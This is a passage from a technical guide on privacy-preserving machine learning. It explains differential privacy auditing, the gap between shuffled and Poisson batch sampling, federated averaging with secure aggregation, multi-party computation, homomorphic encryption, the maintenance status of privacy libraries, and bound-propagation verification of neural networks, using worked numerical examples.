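Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a strange X-ray and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the X-ray as present for 300 models in the first group and 50 in the second. If δ is negligible, the formula gives log(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the formula to the attack's "absent" answers and keeps the larger result. In this example, the "absent" answers give only log(0.95/0.70), or about 0.3.

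The auditor must also allow for luck. If an attack detected the canary once and never raised a false alarm, the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite ε. Auditors therefore replace the TPR with the lowest value consistent with the data and the FPR with the highest. In the X-ray example, these are about 27% and 6.5%, which reduces the bound to 1.4 at 95% confidence. This refutes a claim of ε = 1. It is consistent with a claim of ε = 2 but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack or a more unusual X-ray might raise the bound.

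### A published guarantee that was false

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its inventors had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21. The auditors took a digit from outside the training set, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with this altered example, called a canary, and 100,000 without it.

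The attack reported the canary whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. With a very cautious allowance for chance, these counts imply ε > 2.79, more than ten times the published value. The attack missed the canary in 95% of the models trained with it, but false alarms were rare enough for the result to refute the claim. Tramèr and colleagues calculate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute it with 99% confidence.

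The cause was a mistake in the noise calculation. The loss function averaged over the batch, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size of 4,096. The code clipped these smaller gradients but then divided the clipping limit by 4,096 when it calculated the noise, making the noise 4,096 times too small. An error of that size must have raised the formal ε far above 2.79, so even this successful audit revealed only part of the problem.

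Tramèr and colleagues suggest a quick test for such mistakes. If the code limits each example's effect on the batch's gradient to at most s, as claimed, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s. The original code failed this test, and correcting it made the model much less accurate. The auditors knew of two other private training projects with very similar errors.

### Auditing with a single training run

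Training thousands of large language models to audit one is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and guesses after training which ones were included.

If δ is zero and ε is 1, the auditor should be right about each canary at most 73% of the time, the same limit as for any record with even odds. Suppose the auditor guesses 800 of 1,000 canaries correctly. The estimated lower bound on ε is then log(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.4, or about 1.25 after allowing for luck, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. The auditor can also decline to guess about canaries that leave little trace.

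The method saves a lot of computation, but its bounds can be loose. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms the bound seems to stay below the true ε however many canaries the auditor uses. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using each canary's numerical score, which carries more information than a yes-or-no guess. This relies on the scores approximately following a bell curve, which the paper conjectures.

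Some published results were also too high because auditors often calculate a bound for several numbers of guesses and report the largest, which favours lucky results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated a well-known audit of an image classifier with 5,000 canaries and corrected for this bias. The correction lowered the measured bound by 34% when the theoretical ε was 1 and by 13% when it was 8. The bound from a tighter version of the audit fell by similar amounts. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided the problem by using separate models to choose their canary and threshold, then discarding those models.

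*PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a ready-made toolkit that auditors can use to convert attack results into lower bounds on ε. One of its examples picks the number of guesses that gives the highest bound, so users should check whether their version corrects for that choice. The corrected results come from white-box audits. According to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, one-run audits aren't yet tight in the black-box setting.

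### Finding bugs inside the code

An audit of the finished model can show that something is wrong, but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the program itself. It runs the code on two datasets that differ in one record and makes the noise functions return the same values both times. If anything else in the program then differs, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also measures how much the input to each noise function changes between runs and compares this with the largest change the code allows for.

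For example, a program might double a count of patients but add only enough noise for a count that changes by 1 when a patient is added. The doubled count changes by 2, so the program needs twice as much noise. The tool can find this error in two quick runs, without training thousands of models.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations, mostly in software for statistics and synthetic data. One program ran two private calculations but counted only one against the privacy budget, and another could set its noise to zero. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of training records. That number is private under the definition Opacus uses, because adding a person changes it. The effect matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, but it remained in the code.

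The tool found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy. This is encouraging but doesn't prove them correct, since a bug may appear only with data that nobody tried. For example, a record may contain the invalid value "not a number". Most comparisons with this value are false, so the record can pass a check that is supposed to limit its size.

Users can also weaken a sound library by editing its code. In *DPOptimizer*, another thread on PyTorch's forum, someone describes changing Opacus to add noise to only some parameters because the original code kept producing errors. If training also changes the other parameters, they carry unprotected information about the data. Opacus's default settings don't provide a cryptographically strong guarantee either. Users who need one must turn on a secure mode, according to *Privacy Engine*, a page of the library's documentation. This mode uses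 a safer source of random numbers and blocks some attacks that exploit rounding.

### Why shuffled batches leak more

Privacy accountants usually assume Poisson sampling, but many large-scale systems shuffle their data into fixed batches, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes. Over a pass of 100 batches, shuffling uses every record exactly once, while Poisson sampling at the same average rate has a 37% chance of leaving out any given record.

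Fixed batches also help an attacker work out which batch contains the target record. Suppose each batch has 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1 to the sum. Before noise is added, each batch without the target totals −100. The batch with the target totals −98 if the target contributes +1, or −99 if a blank has replaced it. Comparing it with the other batches helps reveal where the target is. Poisson sampling fills each batch independently, so the other batches give no such clue.

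In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared ε under Poisson sampling and shuffling for one pass of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5. The Poisson calculation gives a value below 1.96, but the true ε with shuffling is above 10.99. Without shuffling it would be about 11.00, so shuffling added almost no protection.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked whether this affected published work. They audited a simplified version of the training method using 101 combinations of settings from two research projects that had shuffled their data. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured ε was substantially higher than the value calculated by assuming Poisson sampling. The table gives some of the largest gaps.

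| Training task | ε from the Poisson calculation | Measured lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These bounds assume an attacker who can choose the gradient of every record, and doing so would ruin a real model. The researchers also audited a network trained on pictures of clothes, with an attacker who could add only the target's gradient and one gradient to each of the other batches. For a stated ε of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the attacker could add only the target's gradient, the measured value stayed below the stated one. The danger to an ordinary patient may therefore be small, but a company that states ε = 3 is promising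 protection against the strongest attacker.

The leak gets worse when a program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, so the same records always stay together. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for this method and 0.09 for proper shuffling. They found the mistake in 290 public code files for ordinary, non-private training, about 2.6% of those they compared. A developer who adds privacy to such code would inherit the mistake.

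A developer who has already trained with shuffled batches can still state a valid guarantee by calculating ε as if the order had been fixed, because shuffling never makes privacy worse than a fixed order does. For E passes through the data, this means treating the whole run as a single release with a noise multiplier of σ/√E. In the earlier example with 60,000 X-rays, 1,000 steps of about 600 images make ten passes, so a noise multiplier of 1 becomes 0.32. This gives an ε of about 18, compared with 2.5 under Poisson sampling.

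### Should a developer turn off Poisson sampling?

Ahamed recommends running Opacus with poisson_sampling=False. Poisson sampling occasionally selects no records, and GPT-2's code fails on an empty batch. Ahamed says the setting switches to sampling without replacement and calls this "a valid DP-SGD variant".

This is bad advice for anyone who intends to report the accountant's ε. According to the Opacus documentation, the setting leaves the user's data loader unchanged and does not fit the accountant's assumptions. The data loader in PyTorch's introductory example doesn't shuffle, so every pass would use the same batches in the same order. Sampling fixed-size batches without replacement wouldn't solve the problem either. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with realistic settings in which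 ε is above 10 for such batches and about 1 for Poisson sampling.

The documentation also says that turning off Poisson sampling can be a good approximation when Poisson sampling isn't feasible. That may be true for some settings, but the measured gaps are too large for a developer to assume it.

Skipping a training step when its batch is empty isn't safe, because the privacy accounting is only valid if every step adds noise. The chance of an empty batch is about e^(−b), where b is the expected batch size. When b is 8, this is about 1 in 3,000, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 28% chance of at least one empty batch. When b is 32, the chance per step is about 1 in 80 trillion. According to Opacus' *DP Data Loader*, the library already gives empty batches the correct shape, so the remaining difficulty is in GPT-2's own code.

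Developers can also pad and trim the batches, as Google did for VaultGemma. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with shuffling. At small values of ε, shuffling gave worse models once its privacy loss was calculated properly, even with an optimistic estimate of that loss.

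## What do federated and encrypted training libraries add?

Differential privacy limits what a trained network can reveal, but the company still holds every X-ray during training, so an employee could copy them or an intruder could steal them. Federated learning reduces this risk by leaving the records at their source. Encrypted computation lets the company compute on data it cannot read.

### One round of federated averaging

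Suppose three hospitals want to train a pneumonia classifier together, but none may send its X-rays elsewhere. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated averaging for this kind of problem, with mobile phones in mind. A central server sends the current parameters to every participant, or client. Each client trains the network on its own data for a while and sends back the new parameters. The server then averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data.

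The table follows one parameter, which starts the round at 0.50.

| Hospital | X-rays | Parameter after local training | X-rays × parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | 180 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 550 |

The new value is 550/1,000, or 0.55. The server sends it to all three hospitals and the next round begins.

The hospitals could instead send a gradient after every training step, but they would have to communicate far more often. In tests on five network designs and four datasets, McMahan and colleagues found that averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. It also worked when clients had different amounts and kinds of data. Each round still transfers a lot of data if the model is large. At four bytes per parameter, a classifier with 1.5 million parameters takes 6 megabytes in each direction, and a model with a billion takes 4 gigabytes.

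Google uses the method in its own products, including the Gboard phone keyboard and smart replies in Android Messages, according to *Parfait*, an announcement of the company's open-source code for private AI (Kiddon and Eruvbetine, 2025).

### What an update gives away

The parameters that a hospital sends back depend on its X-rays, and sometimes anyone who has the parameters can reconstruct the X-rays. This is easiest when the hospital trains on one image for one step. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient is an input times an error signal, and the bias's gradient is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 2 and the error signal is 3, the weight gradients are 3, 6 and 6 and the bias gradient is 3. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the inputs, which in the network's first layer are the pixels of the X-ray.

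Federated averaging sends parameters rather than gradients, but this makes little difference here because the server's operator knows the old parameters and can subtract them from the new ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights change by −0.03, −0.06 and −0.06 and the bias by −0.03, so the same division works.

A larger batch mixes the gradients of many images, and several local steps make the calculation even harder. ReLU can undo some of this protection. If a neuron outputs zero for every image except one, its whole gradient comes from that image, and the division recovers the image exactly. A dishonest operator can choose the starting parameters to make this more likely.

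### Hiding single updates with masks

The server needs only the totals in the table's bottom row to calculate the average. Secure aggregation provides these totals without revealing any hospital's own figures. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose A and B agree on 612, A and C on 275, and B and C on 831. The hospitals keep only the last three digits of every result, so 1,550 becomes 550. If a result is negative, they add 1,000 until it is positive, so −776 becomes 224.

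| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 + 612 + 275 | 927 |
| B | 180 − 612 + 831 | 399 |
| C | 330 − 275 − 831 | 224 |

The three numbers add up to 1,550, which becomes 550, the correct total. A's 927 reveals nothing by itself, because the random masks made every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. The hospitals can add up their numbers of X-rays in the same way, so the server can calculate 0.55 without its operator learning the size of each hospital's dataset. Real systems convert the parameters to whole numbers and use a range large enough to hold the biggest possible total.

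Every parameter needs its own masks, but the hospitals don't have to send each other millions of random numbers. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that in SecAgg, the first practical protocol of this kind, two clients use a shared secret key to derive a short seed, and each expands the seed into the same long list of masks. The number of pairs still grows quickly, from 3 with three hospitals to 499,500 with 1,000 phones. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each client with only a few others, so going from 1,000 clients to 10,000 multiplies the server's workload by about 13 instead of 100.

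Clients often lose their connection partway through a round. If C drops out before sending its number, the numbers from A and B add up to 326 instead of 220, because nothing cancels the masks they share with C. To prepare for this, SecAgg has every client split its key into pieces and give them to the others. When C drops out, A and B send the server their pieces of C's key, and the server uses them to reconstruct the leftover masks and remove them.

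This repair can expose C's figure if C was only slow. Once the server has C's masks, its operator can remove them from the late message and read C's figure, 330. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the rule that keeps the figures secret: the remaining clients help remove the pairwise masks of a client that dropped out, or the individual mask of a client that stayed, but never both for the same client.

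According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), SecAgg works if the number of clients minus the number that drop out is greater than the number that collude. Three hospitals can therefore tolerate one dropout and one colluder. But in a group this small, the total can reveal a hospital's figure even if the summation is perfectly secure. If hospital A drops out, C can subtract its own figure from the published total to get B's exact figure.

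Masks also rule out some ways of saving bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes a common one, in which each client sends only its largest parameters. Two clients' masks cancel only for the parameters that both send, so if the clients choose different parameters, random numbers remain in the total.

Hiding individual updates from the server also hides harmful ones. Suppose C wants the shared parameter to be 0.90 and can guess that A and B will contribute a total of 220. C submits 680 instead of 330, which brings the total to 900. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that such attacks are difficult to detect because the server cannot inspect individual updates and may have no data of its own to test the model on.

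The finished network can still reveal its training data, so developers combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. Each of 100 phones can clip its update and add noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that the total needs. The variances of independent noise add up, so the total has the full standard deviation. If half the phones drop out, it has only 71% of the intended standard deviation, and the privacy budget has to allow for that.

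When many phones train a network together, this noise can protect everything one person contributed, rather than a single record. With only three hospitals, noise large enough to hide one hospital's entire contribution would overwhelm the average and ruin the network. The hospitals would do better to run DP-SGD locally and protect each patient.

### Calculating with random shares

Secure aggregation can only add numbers. Secure multi-party computation can also do other calculations, including training a whole network, by splitting each private number among several computers.

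Suppose a hospital wants to hide the number 42 from three servers run by different organisations. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 17 and 88, and chooses a third, 37, so that the last two digits of the sum are 42. Each server gets one of these numbers, called a share. Even if two of the organisations combine their shares, they can't work out anything about the hidden number, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99.

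If another hospital splits 30 into 65, 91 and 74, each server can add the two shares it holds. The results are 82, 79 and 11, which add up to 172, or 72 modulo 100. The servers do not have to communicate until they combine these results.

Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 6 and y = 7. They also need shares of three prepared numbers that none of them knows: random values a = 2 and b = 4, and their product c = 8. The servers jointly reveal x − a, which is 4, and y − b, which is 3. These differences disclose nothing about x and y because a and b are random. The product is then

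xy = c + 4b + 3a + (4 × 3) = 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42

Every term on the right is either a secret multiplied by a public number or a public number alone, so each server can calculate its share of the answer. But the servers have to exchange messages to reveal the differences for each multiplication, and a neural network contains a great many multiplications.

*Private Machine Learning in TensorFlow using Secure Computation* (Dahl, Mancuso and colleagues, 2018) presented an early framework that let developers use secure computation from ordinary machine learning code. The framework became the tf-encrypted library.

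### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. For example, a hospital can encrypt an X-ray, a company can run its network on the encrypted version, and the hospital can decrypt the result. Most current libraries hide each number using a secret key and a little random noise.

Suppose the secret key is 7, and we again keep only the last three digits. To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random number a and calculates b = 7a + 100m + noise. The encrypted number is the pair (a, b).

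- To encrypt 3, it picks a = 412 and noise of 2. Then b is 2,884 + 300 + 2 = 3,186, so the pair is (412, 186).
- To encrypt 4, it picks a = 865 and noise of −3. Then b is 6,055 + 400 − 3 = 6,452, so the pair is (865, 452).

The company adds the two pairs and gets (277, 638). The hospital decrypts this with its key, 7, by calculating 638 − 7 × 277 = −1,301, which becomes 699. This rounds to 700, so the sum is 7. The company has added 3 and 4 without knowing either number. Real keys are long lists of numbers, since anyone could guess a key of 7.

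The noise makes the encryption secure, but it grows with every operation. Once it passes 50 in this example, the result rounds to the wrong hundred. Multiplication makes noise grow much faster than addition does.

Some schemes return approximate answers with the noise still in them, which can expose the key. If the hospital published 699 instead of 7, the company could calculate that 7 × 277 must end in 939 and solve for the key. Microsoft, whose SEAL library offers such a scheme, warns that most homomorphic encryption gives weaker security guarantees than traditional encryption.

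### Why ReLU and depth cost so much

Computing ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, which is hard for a computer that can't read the number. In multi-party computation, the sign depends on all the shares together, so a server that holds 17 cannot tell whether the total is 42 or 62, which might represent −38. The servers have to compare the numbers digit by digit while keeping every digit secret, and this takes several rounds of messages.

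Suppose each ReLU layer needs ten rounds of messages and each round takes 20 milliseconds over the internet. A network with 50 such layers waits 10 seconds for messages before it classifies an image. Over a thousand training steps, the forward passes alone would involve almost three hours of waiting. Servers in the same building wait much less, but they may be easier for one organisation to control.

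With homomorphic encryption, the server can add and multiply but usually can't compare. Microsoft says that comparisons are in most cases infeasible in SEAL and that a program cannot branch on encrypted data. Developers therefore replace ReLU with a formula made of additions and multiplications. For inputs between −1 and 1, a reasonable choice is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.094 + 0.5z + 0.469z²

At z = 1 this gives 1.06, close to the correct value of 1, but at z = 10 it gives about 52 instead of 10. The developer has to keep every value in the network within the range where the formula works, which often requires retraining the network.

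Deep networks are slow to run on encrypted data because the noise builds up from one layer to the next. One common set of SEAL settings allows two multiplications in a row. A single layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and then squares the total uses both. A deeper network needs either larger encrypted numbers, which slow down every operation, or bootstrapping, a procedure that reduces the noise but takes a lot of computation.

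At those settings, an encrypted message takes up 393,216 bytes and can hold 4,096 numbers. The same numbers would take 16,384 bytes in ordinary 32-bit form, so encryption makes them 24 times larger. Putting only one number in each message makes the data about 98,000 times larger. Small choices in the code can therefore determine whether an encrypted network is usable. Microsoft says efficient and inefficient programs can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude.

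Because of this overhead, encrypted prediction with a small network is much more practical than encrypted training of a large one. Homomorphic encryption also suits one data owner better than several, because most schemes have a single secret key. In the three-hospital example, whoever held the key could decrypt everyone's X-rays. Microsoft advises that homomorphic encryption is probably not a reasonable choice when several owners want to compute together.

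### Choosing a library

Flower and NVIDIA FLARE organise federated training and work with several machine learning frameworks. Flower includes the secure aggregation protocol SecAgg+, but developers have to turn it on. FLARE can encrypt the updates homomorphically, so the server adds them up without its operator being able to read them, and the participants decrypt the total.

PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, lets a hospital keep its records on its own server while an outside researcher submits code to run on them. The hospital reviews the code and decides whether to release the result, so privacy depends partly on how well its staff can judge what the result reveals.

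CrypTen, from Meta, brings multi-party computation to PyTorch, mainly for research. OpenFHE provides several kinds of homomorphic encryption and is the most flexible of these libraries for specialists. Version 1.3.0 added a way for two parties to carry out bootstrapping together, a feature the project credits to a paper on the joint analysis of cancer data. Multi-party support helps with the single-key problem because no hospital has to hold the whole key.

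Concrete ML, from the French company Zama, converts ordinary models into versions that run on encrypted inputs. It handles functions like ReLU by looking up the answer in an encrypted table. These tables have to be small, so the library rounds the model's numbers to a few bits, which can reduce accuracy.

| Library | What it protects | From whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Raw records, and single updates if SecAgg+ is on | The server's operator | Updates are readable without SecAgg+ |
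| NVIDIA FLARE | Raw records, and single updates if encryption is on | The server's operator | Anyone with the key can decrypt updates |
| PySyft | Records on the owner's server | Outside researchers | Relies on the owner's review |
| CrypTen | Data and parameters, as shares | Each computing party | Fails if the parties pool their shares |
| OpenFHE | Encrypted inputs and results | The party doing the calculation | Requires expertise in cryptography |
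| Concrete ML | Encrypted inputs and results | The company running the model | Low numerical precision |

Most of this protection assumes that the other parties may try to learn private data but will follow the protocol. A company that receives an encrypted X-ray can't read it, but it could run a network that is cheaper to run than the one it promised, and the encryption would not reveal the substitution.

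### What became of five projects from 2020

A hospital that adopts one of these libraries also depends on someone maintaining it. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues urged AI developers to support open-source work on private machine learning, and named OpenMined, Microsoft SEAL, tf-encrypted, tf-federated and nGraph-HE as examples. These projects have had very different histories since then.

Microsoft still actively maintains SEAL. It released version 4.4.4 in about August 2026, which corrected the encoding of some large negative numbers, among other fixes. Microsoft no longer publishes new versions on NuGet, the main package index for .NET, so .NET developers have to build their own packages.

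Google has reorganised TensorFlow Federated (tf-federated) and moved it to a new home called Parfait. Kiddon and Eruvbetine report that its core language no longer depends on TensorFlow. Google's *TensorFlow Federated* page shows that developers were still changing the code in about July 2026, but packaged releases have been much rarer. The newest release listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tensorflow-federated* is 0.89.0, and Enterprise DNA, a data training company, dates the version before it to September 2024. Anyone who installs the package therefore gets much older code than the developers use.

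By contrast, tf-encrypted appears dormant. In October 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *tf-encrypted* page listed the last release as more than two years old. A few months later, SourcePulse's *tf-encrypted* page listed the last code change as about a year old and described the library as experimental and unsuitable for production. The group that wrote tf-encrypted also wrote Moose, a separate system for encrypted machine learning, but Ecosyste.ms recorded no code changes to Moose after March 2024.

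Besides PySyft, OpenMined maintains TenSEAL, a Python library built on SEAL. FLARE uses TenSEAL for encrypted updates. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to TenSEAL's code in February 2026 and listed 136 open issues.

nGraph-HE has the poorest outlook. Intel built it on nGraph, its software for running neural networks on different processors. Intel's *HE-Transformer for nGraph* announced plans to add multi-party computation and PyTorch support. Intel later absorbed nGraph into another product, OpenVINO, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the encrypted version. A new project would be safer with SEAL or OpenFHE.

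### Which threats remain

None of these techniques replaces differential privacy, because all of them can produce exactly the same network as ordinary training, including anything it has memorised. Developers therefore combine them with differential privacy. Kiddon and Eruvbetine say that Gboard uses federated learning with formal differential privacy. They also describe a system in which secure hardware lets a phone check, before it uploads anything, which software will decrypt its data. This avoids much of the overhead of encrypted computation, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

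| Technique | Someone reads the raw records during training | Someone reads one client's update | The finished model reveals a record | A client sends a harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Prevents central collection | No protection | No protection | Server can inspect updates |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Prevents central collection | Protects, unless too many clients collude | No protection | Harder to detect |
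| Multi-party computation | Protects, unless too many servers collude | Protects on the same condition | No protection | Harder to detect |
| Homomorphic encryption | Protects from anyone without the key | Protects from anyone without the key | No protection | Harder to detect |
| DP-SGD on a central server | No protection | Does not apply | Limits the risk, depending on ε | Does not apply |

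## How does a verifier prove something about a neural network?

A verifier takes a neural network f, a set X of inputs and a description of a forbidden output. It either proves that no input in X leads to a forbidden output or finds an input that does.

For the hospital's X-ray, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most r. The forbidden outputs are those in which some other label scores at least as high as "pneumonia". Verifiers usually handle each of the other labels separately. They add a final layer that subtracts that label's score from the pneumonia score, then check whether the difference can be zero or less for any image in X.

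X can cover a range of situations, not just inputs close to one example. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. In one case, X was a range of distances, angles and speeds with another aircraft directly ahead, and the forbidden output was the advice "clear of conflict".

The file formats can confuse newcomers because a specification defines a counterexample to the property, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool that reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable) has therefore proved the property, and one that reports "sat" has found a violation.

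### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each be anything from −1 to 1. It has two neurons and one output:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. The simplest approach tracks the range of each value. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to be 2, but z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

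Straight lines preserve it. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 1, which meets it at both ends of the range. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (0.5z1 + 1) + (0.5z2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, and the limit falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier next splits the problem by the sign of z1.

- If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0, so y ≤ 0.5z2 + 1 ≤ 2.
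- If z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU gives z1, so y ≤ z1 + 0.5z2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. This can still be 3, so this case needs another split.
  - If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2.
  - If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2.

The limit is 2 in every case, so y never exceeds 2.5. Three short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

The claim that y never exceeds 1.5 is false, because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. Splitting can't prove a false claim, so a verifier also needs a way to find counterexamples. Some tools look for one before they attempt a proof. NNV, for example, does this by running the network on a fixed number of samples, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

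Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the input. Branch and bound splits a question into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Both calculations above are sound because 4 and 3 are upper limits on y. A verifier is complete if it can prove or disprove every property it accepts, given enough time. Bound propagation alone isn't complete, because its limit of 3 leaves open whether y can exceed 2.5. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because the network reduces to a weighted sum once every neuron's state is fixed.

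If you stop branch and bound early, the highest limit among the cases so far is still a sound result. In the example, that limit is 3 after the first split.

### How CROWN finds its lines

Many current verifiers build on CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It applies the straight-line idea to networks with many layers. Suppose a neuron's total z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, ReLU gives 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and CROWN uses two lines:

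ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1, as before.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process until it has a weighted sum of the inputs, whose highest value over a box of inputs is easy to find. The method needs the bounds l and u for every neuron, so it first runs the same procedure on each earlier layer in turn.

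For a network with m layers of n neurons, the time to calculate the bounds grows in proportion to m²n³, far more slowly than if it doubled with each extra neuron. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so graphics processors can do it quickly.

The slope of the lower line, α, can be chosen. CROWN's rule sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. In the small network, this gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1, so the lower limit on y is −2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. No simple rule is best for every neuron because the best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron's output.

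α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Fast and Complete*, adjusts the slopes by following a gradient, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the program can stop at any point without losing soundness. It can also improve l and u for the earlier layers at the same time. The main alternative, linear programming, finds the best possible limit for a fixed set of straight-line constraints, but it normally takes l and u as given. α-CROWN can therefore produce tighter limits as well as faster ones.

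### Making the splits count

Bound propagation has a weakness when a verifier combines it with splitting. Add a third neuron to the small network, with z3 = x1 − 0.5, and change the output to

w = 3 × ReLU(z3) − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

The claim that w never exceeds 1 is true. If x1 is at most 0.5, the first term is 0 and w can't be positive. If x1 is larger, the other two terms subtract at least 2x1, so w is at most x1 − 1.5.

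After splitting on all three neurons, the verifier reaches a case in which z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0. No input satisfies all three conditions, because the first two add up to 2x1 ≤ 0, whereas the third requires x1 to be at least 0.5. But plain bound propagation considers only the original ranges of the inputs, so it calculates w = 3x1 − 1.5 ≤ 1.5, which is above 1. The verifier has no neurons left to split, so it cannot resolve this case.

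Xu and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had often assumed branch and bound was complete without dealing with this problem. Their verifier used a linear programming solver to catch impossible cases, but only when necessary, because such solvers are slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

β-CROWN removes the need for the solver. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add each split condition to the formula, multiplied by a number β that is at least 0. In the impossible case, z1 and z2 are at most 0, so subtracting a positive multiple of either can only raise the total, and the result is still a valid upper limit. With both multipliers set to 1.5,

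w ≤ 3x1 − 1.5 − 1.5z1 − 1.5z2 = −1.5

The x1 terms cancel and the case is settled. Including z3 ≥ 0 in the same way and raising all three multipliers together would lower the limit without bound, which shows that the case is empty. The program finds good multipliers by following a gradient, as it does for the slopes. Any multiplier of at least 0 gives a sound limit.

The next table shows the effect on two image classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested. Both had received adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The percentages are certified accuracy, the share of test images that each method proved safe for every change within the radius.

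| Method | Handwritten digits, r = 0.3 | Time per image | CIFAR-10, r = 2/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s | 35.5% | 0.6 s |
| Semidefinite programming | 43.4% | Over 20 hours | 39.6% | Over 25 hours |
| β-CROWN with splitting | 70.5% | 21.1 s | 44.0% | 5.8 s |
| Highest possible, given attacks | 76.5% | | 50.0% | |

On the digits, CROWN alone could prove robustness for very few images because its limits were too loose, although the network was much more robust than that. The last row is the maximum any verifier could prove, since an attack had already changed the label of the other images. For the 6% of images between β-CROWN's result and that maximum, nobody had a proof or a counterexample.

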